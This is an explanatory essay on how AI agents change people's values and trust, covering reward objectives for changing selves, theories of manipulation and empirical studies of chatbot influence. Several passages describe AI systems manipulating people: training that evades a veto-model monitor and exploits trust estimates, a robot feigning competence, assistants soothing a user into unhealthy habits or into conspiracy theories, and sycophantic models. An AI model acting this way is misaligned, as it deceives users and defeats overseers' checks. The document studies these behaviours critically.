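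The path-specific method has much the same practical difficulties as the modelling approach. Beyond a single step, designers cannot identify the effects it relies on from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when that state consists of beliefs.

Modelling helps only if the constraints are right. The veto model in the booking experiment was an explicit constraint, and training produced a form of influence that the veto model did not detect. A limit on changes in trust would apply to the agent's estimate of trust, and the best predictor in Zhang and colleagues' study got people's ratings of a robot's competence exactly right only about half the time. The failure of Meta's twelfth version suggests that an agent trained hard against such an estimate will learn to exploit its errors. A constraint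 that works in a trial with a weak agent may therefore fail with a stronger one.

Ignoring the agent's effect on the person still has a drawback that modelling it avoids. In the earlier example of the robot with the tray of glasses, working fast earned the highest task reward. If the objective ignores the robot's effect on trust, explaining and feigning competence earn no extra credit, so the robot works fast every time and does neither. The designer could bring the explanations back by rewarding them directly, but a confident, misleading commentary would earn that reward too unless the designer also checked what the robot says against its actual reliability.

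## Which changes in a person's values are legitimate

Maths tutors and conspiracy theory websites both change people, so a designer who models an agent's influence, or removes the reward for it, still has to decide which changes the agent may bring about. This question is already practical, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifts in moral judgement that persisted for 14 days.

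Carroll and colleagues introduce the problem with an example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must either overrule what she wants now or break an instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

In a variation on the example, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health makes her more satisfied than nagging her about vegetables. It therefore supports her unhealthy habits, and she ends up content. By then she approves of everything the assistant did, though it would have horrified her at the start.

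### When no policy suits every self

For each cognitive state $\theta$ that Alice could reach, one policy $\pi$ (or several) is best if the scores from that state apply throughout, even at moments when she is in another state. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_{\theta}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\dots+R_{\theta}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)\big].$$

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy maximises this sum for every $\theta$ the person could reach. For example, refusing to order fast food is best for the health-conscious Alice, but ordering it is best for the Alice who has changed her mind. There is no ambiguity if one Alice likes vegetable soup and another loves it, but both rank it first, because making soup is then best for both.

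An agent that maximises real-time reward, which scores each moment by the person's state at that moment, can act against a preference that all of the person's selves share. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructions, a person starts in a state that gives 5 points when the agent does nothing and 0 when it acts. Acting moves them into a state that gives 25 points when the agent does nothing and 20 when it acts. Both selves would rather the agent did nothing. Over ten steps, though, doing nothing totals 50 points, while acting at every step except the last totals $0+8\times20+25=185$.

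### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They differ mainly in which of the person's selves does the scoring.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Only the present self lives through the moment | Rewards the agent for making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Permits any influence that the last self approves of |
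| Initial reward | The person at the start | The agent seems to gain nothing by changing anyone's mind | Holds people to old preferences, and can still change them |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the agent | Allows for ordinary development | Gives no credit for doing better than that development, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the agent must leave their natural development unchanged | Rules out influence | Rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
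| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | The agent has no later reward to plan for | Still favours clickbait, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self whom the designer picks as the right judge | Works if the pick is right | Somebody has to pick, and the agent may still push the person away from that self |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leaves no self worse off than without the agent | One dissenting self can leave only inaction |

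Developers already use rough versions of several of these, mostly without deciding to. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its replies comes close to final reward, or to myopic reward if the training considers one reply at a time. Learning users' preferences once and then optimising for them over long conversations comes close to initial reward. Carroll and colleagues warn that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

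Initial reward can trap people in the values they started with, although it looks the safest of the eight. In the cooking game, where handling onions makes the plate-loving person fonder of them, a robot that goes by the original scores has a reason to stop the person from putting an onion in the pot, even when the onion would help the team. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that maximises a man's initial reward will encourage any unhealthy patterns of thought he endorses when he starts using it, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Measuring his preferences again may not help, because by then he may say that he wants to stay as he is.

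Maximising a person's initial reward can also lead them to lose the preferences it serves. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it and no longer wants that life. An assistant that maximises his initial reward would still push him into poetry and keep him there, because that reward reflects his original ambition, even though he now scores every step at −10.

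Natural-shifts reward leads to the same result, since it judges outcomes by the values Derek would have had without the assistant, and he would have stayed ambitious. Final reward has a stranger solution, in which the assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops, so that he becomes a would-be poet again and approves of the poetry he has written. Under real-time reward, the assistant leaves Derek alone, which seems right, but the same rule leads the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

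Carroll and colleagues' example of Diana makes it hard to argue that Bob's case was simply badly scored. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she wants them, even at times when she will be tired and won't welcome them. The actions, transitions and rewards are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the system to leave Bob alone, and no rule based only on the mathematical structure can do both.

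An obvious objection is that the description omits whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but doubt that designers could ever measure everything relevant and include it in the rewards. They add that nudging Diana might be paternalistic, since she may have good reason to rest. To treat Bob and Diana differently, a designer needs to know something about what changed or how it changed, as well as how each self scores the change.

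### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to avoid picking a judge. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every self prefer the agent's policy to inaction, or at least not mind:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}R_{\theta}\right]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_{t}R_{\theta}\right]\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest. The rule doesn't compare one self's scores with another's, so it avoids the arithmetic that counted the converted Bob nine times.

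ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher and could be persuaded by the AI system to become either. Each of Taylor's possible future selves would prefer their own career, but all the selves agree that staying undecided is worst. Encouraging either career therefore passes, while doing nothing fails the efficiency test. ParetoUD then chooses between the two careers arbitrarily, which seems a poor way to make such a decision.

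*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) criticises the rule because inaction always satisfies it. This is slightly wrong, since inaction always passes the veto but can fail on efficiency, as Taylor's case shows. The practical worry that the rule can leave a system unable to act is still sound. The original Bob scores any exposure to conspiracy theories below doing nothing, so the system is not allowed to do anything else. The trainer is never allowed to nudge Diana. Alice's assistant is not allowed to enforce her ban or break it, though it could still look for a healthy dinner that both Alices would prefer to what she would have eaten without the assistant.

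The rule also becomes stricter as agents become more powerful, because every self an agent could bring about has a veto, even if the agent never brings it about. An agent that can turn someone into a fanatic who resents all help has to satisfy that fanatic. The comparison with inaction also causes trouble when someone is already on a bad course. A person sliding into addiction has a reachable self who wants the drug more than anything, and that self can veto treatment.

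### Philosophers on changing selves

Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which asked whether people have any reason to act on desires they have lost. Parfit distinguished conditional desires, which people want fulfilled only if they still have them, from unconditional ones. Someone who plans to swim this evening usually means to do it only if they still feel like it, but a young person may want to become a poet even if they later stop wanting to. Alice's request is clearly unconditional, because its whole purpose is to bind an Alice who disagrees. This gives the assistant a reason to hold firm. But honouring every unconditional desire would go too far, because people later drop many sincere ambitions, and an agent could spend years steering someone who is content with their work towards a career they no longer want.

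Parfit also described the *present-aim theory*, on which it is rational to act on one's current aims without giving special weight to later ones. A person can at least use this theory, but for an agent "now" keeps moving, so the assistant would lock the biscuit tin for Alice in the morning and open it for her at night. Fixing "now" at the start gives initial reward, which has the problems shown by Derek's case. On the rival *self-interest theory*, it is rational to do what is best for oneself over one's whole life. An agent could follow this theory only with a standard of "best" that doesn't belong to any particular moment, and Parfit doubted that people can take that view, since they always judge from some point in time.

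L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices, such as whether to become a parent, that can change what a person values. Until they have had the experience, they can't know what it will be like or what values they will come to hold. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this to AI assistants. An assistant that anchors users to their present values may keep them from experiences through which people grow, and one that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to their future selves. In that paper's model, stronger anchoring made the population worse off, but quickly updating the assistant's picture of its users could offset some of the damage.

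Paul's argument explains what an agent can't know better than it guides what the agent does. An assistant might have data on the satisfaction of thousands of parents and still not know what parenthood would be like for this user. Yet the user has asked for advice, and saying nothing would influence them too. Personal growth can also be used to excuse too many changes in values. Bob's conversion gave him values he couldn't have appreciated beforehand, and an assistant that updates quickly would adopt them as readily as a new parent's.

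Richard Pettigrew came to the problem after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) he treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The person should choose the option with the highest weighted average,

$$U=\sum_i w_i\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the option's value to self $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are close to one's present values, and some weight to past selves whose sacrifices one is now benefiting from.

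The formula gives a sensible answer for Bob. If the converted Bob has weight $w$, each exposure is worth $100w-100(1-w)=200w-100$, which is positive only when $w$ is above one half. The converted Bob's values are nothing like the original's, so $w$ should be below one half, and the system should leave Bob alone.

An agent could get around this by changing Bob's values slowly. If it shifts them a little each week and recalculates the weights from his current values each time, his next self will always be similar to his present one and always get a generous weight. Carroll and colleagues raise a related objection, that recalculating weights at every decision can produce inconsistent plans even when each set of weights is reasonable. Pettigrew wrote about people choosing for themselves, whereas an agent that earns reward from Bob's later preferences has a reason to shift the values against which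 similarity is measured.

### Manipulation

Another approach is to give more weight to how the agent changed the person than to how the person would judge the change before and after it. Changes made through manipulation are usually considered illegitimate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll and three other researchers, finds that existing notions of manipulation depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

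A system has an incentive if it gains when the person changes. It has intent, in the paper's sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the same framework to European law, explains that this doesn't require a human-like mind. The intent criterion is meant to separate a systematic pattern of influence from an accident. Intent is hard to establish in practice. For example, Williams and colleagues' chatbots singled out exploitable users even though nobody had given them a built-in model of the users.

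Harm is an unreliable test, though it looks like the most important of the four. Someone who tricks a patient into taking a useful medicine has manipulated the patient without making them worse off. Measuring harm also requires a standard for what is good for the person, and that standard is in dispute when their values are changing.

Many researchers therefore rely on covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which people know about and freely accept, and from coercion, which they know about but don't accept. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them.

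*Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* reports the standard objection to the view that manipulation must be covert, which is that clear cases can take place in the open. A companion app that tells users it will be lonely if they log off is openly using guilt to influence them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

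### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran think influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so they set conditions for it. They divide preferences into four layers. For example, Alice has a short-term want (fries tonight), an instrumental goal (lower cholesterol), an identity (someone who looks after herself) and more abstract values such as security. The agent estimates her long-run well-being and tries to improve it using only policies that meet five conditions. One, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast the agent may shift her preferences.

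*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how much they disagree at each step, given her preference state $\theta_t$ and the situation $s_t$, the condition is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t)\;\leq\;\varepsilon_{\text{coh}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the amount of conflict the designer will tolerate. One measure that Kanwal and Tran suggest is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the choices that different layers favour, which is 0 when the layers agree and at most 1 for two layers. Suppose Alice's short-term wants favour fast food with probability 0.9 and her values with probability 0.1. The divergence is about 0.53. If she learns to enjoy healthy food, so that both probabilities are 0.1, it falls to 0. It also falls to 0 if the assistant soothes her until both are 0.9. Coherence therefore can't distinguish helping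 Alice live up to her values from talking her out of them.

*Reflective endorsement* limits $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$, Alice's dissatisfaction with the whole trajectory $\tau$ when she judges it from her last preference state $\theta_T$. Her dissatisfaction is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The condition protects Derek if his last state is the poet's, but it has the same weakness as final reward, since the contented Alice and the converted Bob both endorse how they got there. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period of time. That would exclude endorsements that come from a passing mood, but not those that come from a lasting conversion.

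*Epistemic integrity* concerns the beliefs on which preferences rest. The agent must not increase the expected factual error in any of them:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\right]\;\leq\;\mathcal{E}(b_t).$$

This condition protects Bob, at least where the conspiracy theories are false. It also stops the assistant from telling Alice that her cholesterol is harmless, but not from telling her she has had a hard week and deserves a treat. Kanwal and Tran deliberately restrict it to factual errors and exclude moral disagreement. Applied literally, it would be too strict for a teacher, who often gives beginners a simplified account and corrects it later.

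The fifth condition, *empowerment under uncertainty*, applies when the agent's estimates of a person's preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict. The less confident the agent is, the more it should keep the person's options open, including the option to change their mind. This is a sensible defence against lock-in, but it works against people who want to bind themselves, such as Alice, whose preferences plainly conflict and who asked for fewer options.

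Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their conditions are the only right ones, and they don't specify the measures or tolerances. But they improve on the usual comparison with inaction. For an educational system, they suggest comparing the student with one who had a human tutor, to see whether the system changes the student more than ordinary teaching would. Somebody still has to decide what kind of tutor to use in the comparison. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough where people's preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction.

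### Four cases

The tests are easier to compare on cases where most people already have a view. The table applies them to a maths tutor, a therapist, an advertiser, and a robot that slows down after dropping something to win back its owner's trust. The robot example comes from Tsoi and colleagues.

| Case | Gains from the change and plans for it | Hides its aim | Hides its methods | Person agrees beforehand | Person approves afterwards |
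|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Usually |
| Therapist | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, to the process | Usually |
| Advertiser | Yes | Rarely | Often | No | Often |
| Robot slowing down | Yes, if trust earns reward | Usually | Usually | No | Probably |

Incentive and intent cannot separate legitimate influence from illegitimate influence here, because all four gain from changing people and plan to do it. If covertness means hiding the aim, most advertising is not covert, since everybody knows that an advertisement is trying to sell something. If it means hiding the methods, tutoring would often count as covert, because few students know why their tutor sets a particular exercise on a particular day. The difference seems to be that the student would probably keep practising after hearing the reason, while some advertisements would stop working if viewers understood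 how they work. A designer could test an agent by explaining a method to some users and checking whether it still has its effect.

The advertiser example also shows that people's approval of a change in their values does little to prove the change was legitimate. A good campaign sells people a car and leaves them pleased with it, so if we judged only by their final preferences, the campaign would be as legitimate as the algebra lessons. Prior agreement separates the two cases better, because the student signed up for the lessons, while the viewer was only trying to watch a film.

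The therapist's case shows that people can't always consent to the result in advance. Someone may start therapy to save a marriage and finish it at peace with a divorce. They might have rejected that outcome at the start, and under ParetoUD their earlier self could veto it. But they agreed to examine what they want without knowing where that would lead, so most people would consider the change legitimate, provided the therapist wasn't aiming for a divorce all along.

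The robot's case is easier than the others in one respect, because trust can be accurate or inaccurate. Suppose the robot handles glasses successfully 90% of the time, and after the accident its owner puts the figure at 60%. If moving slowly brings the estimate back to 90%, the owner's error falls from 30 percentage points to 0. If the robot overdoes the careful movements and the estimate rises to 98%, the owner trusts it too much, but epistemic integrity would still permit the change because an error of 8 points is smaller than one of 30. The condition needs a limit on overshooting, or the robot could use any mistaken distrust to justify winning too much trust. There is no comparable figure for checking Alice's changing view of health and pleasure.

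### Approval that the influence produced

Governments faced this question before AI designers did. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended *nudges*, small changes to how choices are presented, such as putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria. They proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein later saw a difficulty with nudges that lead to experiences that change people's values. People may judge such a nudge legitimate only because it changed the values they judge it by. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) proposes a stronger test, that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues' unambiguous desirability extends this idea to every self and to long sequences of actions.

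Pettigrew's version is less restrictive than it sounds because only a person's *global* judgements have to agree. A person's *local* values are the ones they have at the moment, while their global values also give some weight to what they care about at other times. Diana doesn't want a nudge while she is on the couch, but she might say yes if asked whether, all things considered, she would rather have a trainer who nudges her on evenings like this one. The original Bob would say no both in the moment and all things considered. The global question is one way to tell Bob and Diana apart, but it requires information that the scores in the model don't contain.

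Alice's instruction to refuse her future requests was a global judgement. If she cancels it at ten at night because she is hungry, the assistant has some reason to remind her of it or suggest waiting until morning. If she explains that her test results have improved and she has thought it over, she has made a new global judgement, and it should replace the old one, which she no longer holds. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* discusses asking users which kinds of influence they would accept, as well as whether they approve later. When Alice first gives the instruction, her assistant could ask what would count as a good reason to drop it.

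Some endorsements should count even though influence produced them. Adults are glad they were taught to read. Their education helped shape that judgement, but the judgement still counts because reading made them better at judging many things, including their schooling. Costello and colleagues' experiments suggest how one might tell such endorsements from those that should count for less. Without its safeguards, GPT-4o could argue people into a conspiracy theory about as easily as out of one, so the agreement it produced was no evidence that the belief was true. If an assistant could just as easily have brought Alice to endorse the opposite way of life, her endorsement gives little support to the one she has.

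*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, uses criteria of this kind to decide when a model has distorted someone's values. It exempts cases where the model corrects a factual mistake and the person's values adjust, or where it helps them express values they already held. It also exempts genuine moral learning, in which the person thinks about the model's view and feels that the new position authentically represents them. An observer can check a correction against the facts, but the feeling of authenticity is much weaker evidence, since the converted Bob presumably has it too.

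*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that, however people feel about the change, satisfying a preference the system has induced isn't the same as serving a commitment that they understand, endorse on reflection and can still revise. It also matters whether they have real alternatives, can refuse or leave, and can change their goals. Alice's contentment would count for more if she sometimes heard the case for her old diet and could easily go back to it. Being able to leave isn't enough, because someone whose preferences have changed may never want to, but without that ability nobody could find out whether their approval would last.

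Tests that use a person's judgement from before the influence work only if someone recorded that judgement. An assistant can ask a new user what kinds of change they would welcome, but only once before its own influence starts to affect the answer. Someone who has talked to assistants since childhood has no judgement from before that influence.

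## How influence on people's values is measured

To attribute a change in someone's values to an agent, researchers need to estimate how those values would have developed without it. Nobody can observe the same person with and without the agent, so researchers compare groups, preferably by randomly assigning people to different agents or to none.

Studies of how AI agents influence people's values need to measure the values themselves. It is easier to ask people whether they liked a chatbot, would take its advice or agree with it on some issue, but those answers can change while their values stay the same.

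Measuring people's values before they talk to the agent shows whether the groups started out alike. Measuring them again after a delay shows whether any change lasts, since answers given right after the conversation partly reflect whatever it brought to mind.

The study also has to be large enough to detect the effect. Researchers often express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. When *d* is 0.5, a study needs about 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. When *d* is 0.2, it needs about 390 per group. Many of the effects that researchers have found over days or weeks of use are about that small.

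### Schwartz's circle of values

Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values express compatible motives, so people tend to endorse them together, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change, which includes independence and excitement, lies opposite conservation, which includes security and tradition. Self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, lies opposite self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people and for nature. Openness to change and self-enhancement make up the half of the circle with a *personal focus*, and conservation and self-transcendence make up the half with a *social focus*.

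The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures these priorities with 57 short portraits of people, three for each value. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores, because someone who answers 5 to everything has the same priorities as someone who answers 3 to everything.

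Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, split the questionnaire into three short forms, each with one portrait per value. They combined the scores for openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), conservation (CO) and self-transcendence (ST) into one measure of personal focus:

$$\frac{4\,\mathrm{OC}+3\,\mathrm{SE}}{7}-\frac{5\,\mathrm{CO}+5\,\mathrm{ST}}{10}.$$

Each group's weight is the number of portraits in it. Two portraits fall between groups and count only towards the respondent's average. A positive score means that personal values outweigh social ones.

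Suppose someone gives the same answers as last time, except that they rate each of the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher. Their personal focus rises by 3/7, or about 0.43. Their average rating also rises, by 3/19 or about 0.16, so their adjusted score for self-transcendence falls by 0.16 even though their answers to those questions haven't changed. A researcher who looked only at adjusted scores might wrongly conclude that this person had become less caring.

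### A ten-minute conversation

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot shifts people's priorities even when its instructions forbid it to take sides. They recruited 200 US adults for three rounds. In each round, every participant read a real dilemma from an online advice forum, wrote advice to the person who had posted it, and filled in one of the short questionnaires. Each dilemma set personal interests against social ones. In one, the poster was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked where they lived.

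Only the middle round differed between groups. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as thinking partners and not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. A control group of 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words in the same interface. The text, which the researchers had compiled from the three models' answers, restated considerations already in the dilemma.

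Immediately after the conversation, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the control group. The differences for Claude and Gemini were 0.38 and 0.31, and effect sizes (*d*) ranged from 0.37 to 0.51. The largest shift was equivalent to rating each self-enhancement portrait one point higher. Most of the change came from higher self-enhancement, while unadjusted ratings of self-transcendence hardly moved. One round later, with a new dilemma and no AI, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

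Everyone in the study, including the control group, read dilemmas, wrote advice and answered repeated questions about values, any of which could have shifted their answers. Comparing the chatbot groups with the control group removes these effects. It also changes the conclusion about how long the shift lasted. In the last round, the average value profiles in the chatbot groups were still about 60% as far from their starting points as they had been straight after the conversation. But the control group had also drifted towards personal focus, without talking to a chatbot, and had caught up by the last round. The remaining distance is therefore not evidence that more than half of the chatbots' effect persisted.

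The delayed measurement matters just as much, because without it the study would look like evidence that chatbots make people more self-interested. Given the later results, it is more likely that the conversation briefly made some of their existing values more prominent. That can still affect a decision, because the values that are prominent while someone is deciding are most likely to guide the choice. A person who asks a chatbot about a job offer and replies to the employer ten minutes later could be deciding under the chatbot's influence.

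The evidence that the shift disappeared is weaker than the evidence that it happened. With 50 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller lasting effect. The last round also came just minutes after the conversation, and the study can't show what happens when people have such conversations every day. Longer-lasting shifts in reported values are possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise in valuing care for others that still had detectable effects four weeks later.

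The control group also spent about four minutes less on the middle round and wrote no messages to the assistant. The shift might therefore come as much from the extra thinking as from what the models wrote. Adding a group that discussed the dilemma with another person, or spent the time making notes, would help to separate the two effects.

Participants' opinions of the chatbot poorly predicted its effect on them, so a company that monitored only user satisfaction would have missed the shift. Their ratings of its likeability, intelligence, trustworthiness and other qualities together explained only 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which was not statistically significant.

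The conversations also influenced participants' advice, which shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The advice did not become more alike across participants, so a study that measured only how similar the answers were would have found no influence.

### Judgements about particular acts

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* makes a stronger claim, from a study of 53 people in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot, for five minutes each. The chatbot had hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. For the other four acts, participants chatted about neutral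 topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and were 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings that it had tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 people had given any rating low enough to be included.

Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate the same thing again, because some of the extremity was chance. This is called regression to the mean. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the same direction as this drift, so its effect is hard to separate from the drift. The average for the neutral conversations would hide the drift because it combines high and low ratings, which would move in opposite directions.

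The researchers therefore split the neutral acts into those with high and low starting ratings. Right after the conversations, ratings had changed only for the acts that people had discussed with the chatbot, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition also fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two conditions narrowed, and their check does not compare the total change from the first rating to the last, so it is uncertain how much of the effect lasted two weeks.

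The study is also better evidence about participants' verdicts than about their values. The chatbot's instructions suggested mitigating factors, such as the pressure someone was under. A participant who thought about that pressure could judge the manager less harshly while still caring just as much about fairness. Many participants became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on which way the chatbot pushed, which a general change in their priorities would not easily explain. Their views on how severely to punish people hardly changed.

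The neutral conversations are a weaker control than the fixed text that Rahman and colleagues used, because they don't show whether five minutes of thinking about the manager, with or without a chatbot, would have softened people's views.

### Closeness, reliance and a taste for AI

Studies that follow people for longer have mostly measured their relationship with the agent. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) followed 992 people who talked with a language model about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile from a long survey.

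In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the model over the days, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. By the end, they also thought it more acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots and to share intimate information with them. Personalisation had no detectable effect on how quickly closeness grew. On the first day, people with either personalised model were less willing to take its advice than the third group (*d* of −0.35 and −0.41), though the group with survey profiles later narrowed the gap. The model meant to use earlier conversations had none that day, so its instructions to personalise may have been enough to make people less willing.

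Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure caused most of the changes. This is plausible, but the trial randomised personalisation and gave everyone the same amount of exposure. It had no group that answered the daily questions without using a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of taking part in a study.

The groups did differ on one measure, which was how comfortable participants felt asking other people for advice. After five days, those who used the unpersonalised model or the one with conversation summaries were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts. Those whose model used survey profiles did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. The researchers' suggested explanation, which still needs testing, is that a model with a long profile of its user seems more obviously mechanical, and so less like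 a substitute for a person.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) first surveyed people's beliefs about sharing emotions with humans and with AI. In two experiments, they asked participants to choose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them to one or the other regardless of their choice. After five minutes, 70.1% of those assigned to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a person.

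In the fourth study, a month-long trial with OpenAI, people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People could choose both. The share choosing an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and 9.5 in the open group, but fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group. The rise seems to depend on what people talked about and cannot come from familiarity with the product alone, since the non-personal group also used ChatGPT daily.

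The main weakness is that the analysis covers only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded people who missed too many conversations or surveys, and those who disliked confiding in a machine may have been the most likely to stop. The personal group also began with a higher preference for AI than the non-personal group, 31.6% against 20.2%. Random assignment usually leaves a smaller gap in groups of this size, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. The analysis adjusts for the starting preference but cannot fully correct for selective dropout.

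A trial can show more convincingly what caused a change in people's values if it varies the strength of the supposed cause. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. Stated intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.83 percentage points higher among people who talked to relationship-seeking versions. The effect peaked at moderate settings, so making a model seek a relationship less strongly would not necessarily reduce its influence.

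*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of flattery in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a model that affirmed the first group's views, stayed neutral with the second and challenged the third. A fourth group had no AI conversations. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations, often about potentially unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

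People with the affirming model were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people with the neutral model (*d* = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their social interactions, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 (*d* = 0.20), although they spent no less time with others. The affirming model had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, which was the closest the study came to measuring a lasting character trait. About 16% of people in the AI groups did not finish, a much lower share than in the OpenAI trial, and dropout did not differ significantly between the three models.

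In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three models without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. A developer who trained a model on these choices would favor the affirming style, which left people less satisfied with the company of others.

| Study | People and duration | Main comparison | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 200, one session | Reading a fixed AI text | Value priorities, for a few minutes |
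| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | 53, with a follow-up after two weeks | Neutral conversations | Verdicts on particular acts |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992, five days | A model without personalisation | Attitudes to chatbots and reliance on their advice, mostly in all groups alike |
| Shi and colleagues | 981, 28 days | Non-personal conversations | Taste for AI as a confidant |
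| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | A neutral model | Reliance on AI for advice, and satisfaction with other people |

None of the longer trials in the table used a value questionnaire, so they cannot rule out a change in values either. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may eventually care less about friendship, or may value it as much as ever and just have another place to talk about their problems. Adding the 19-portrait form to such a trial would take each participant a few minutes.

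### Trials, conversation records and simulated users

Trials are the best way to identify causes, but participants know that researchers are watching, and few trials last longer than a month. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares trials with two other sources of evidence. Records of real conversations show what people do when nobody has set them a task, but events in users' lives can produce changes that look like the agent's influence. Simulated users let researchers test harmful agents without exposing anyone to them.

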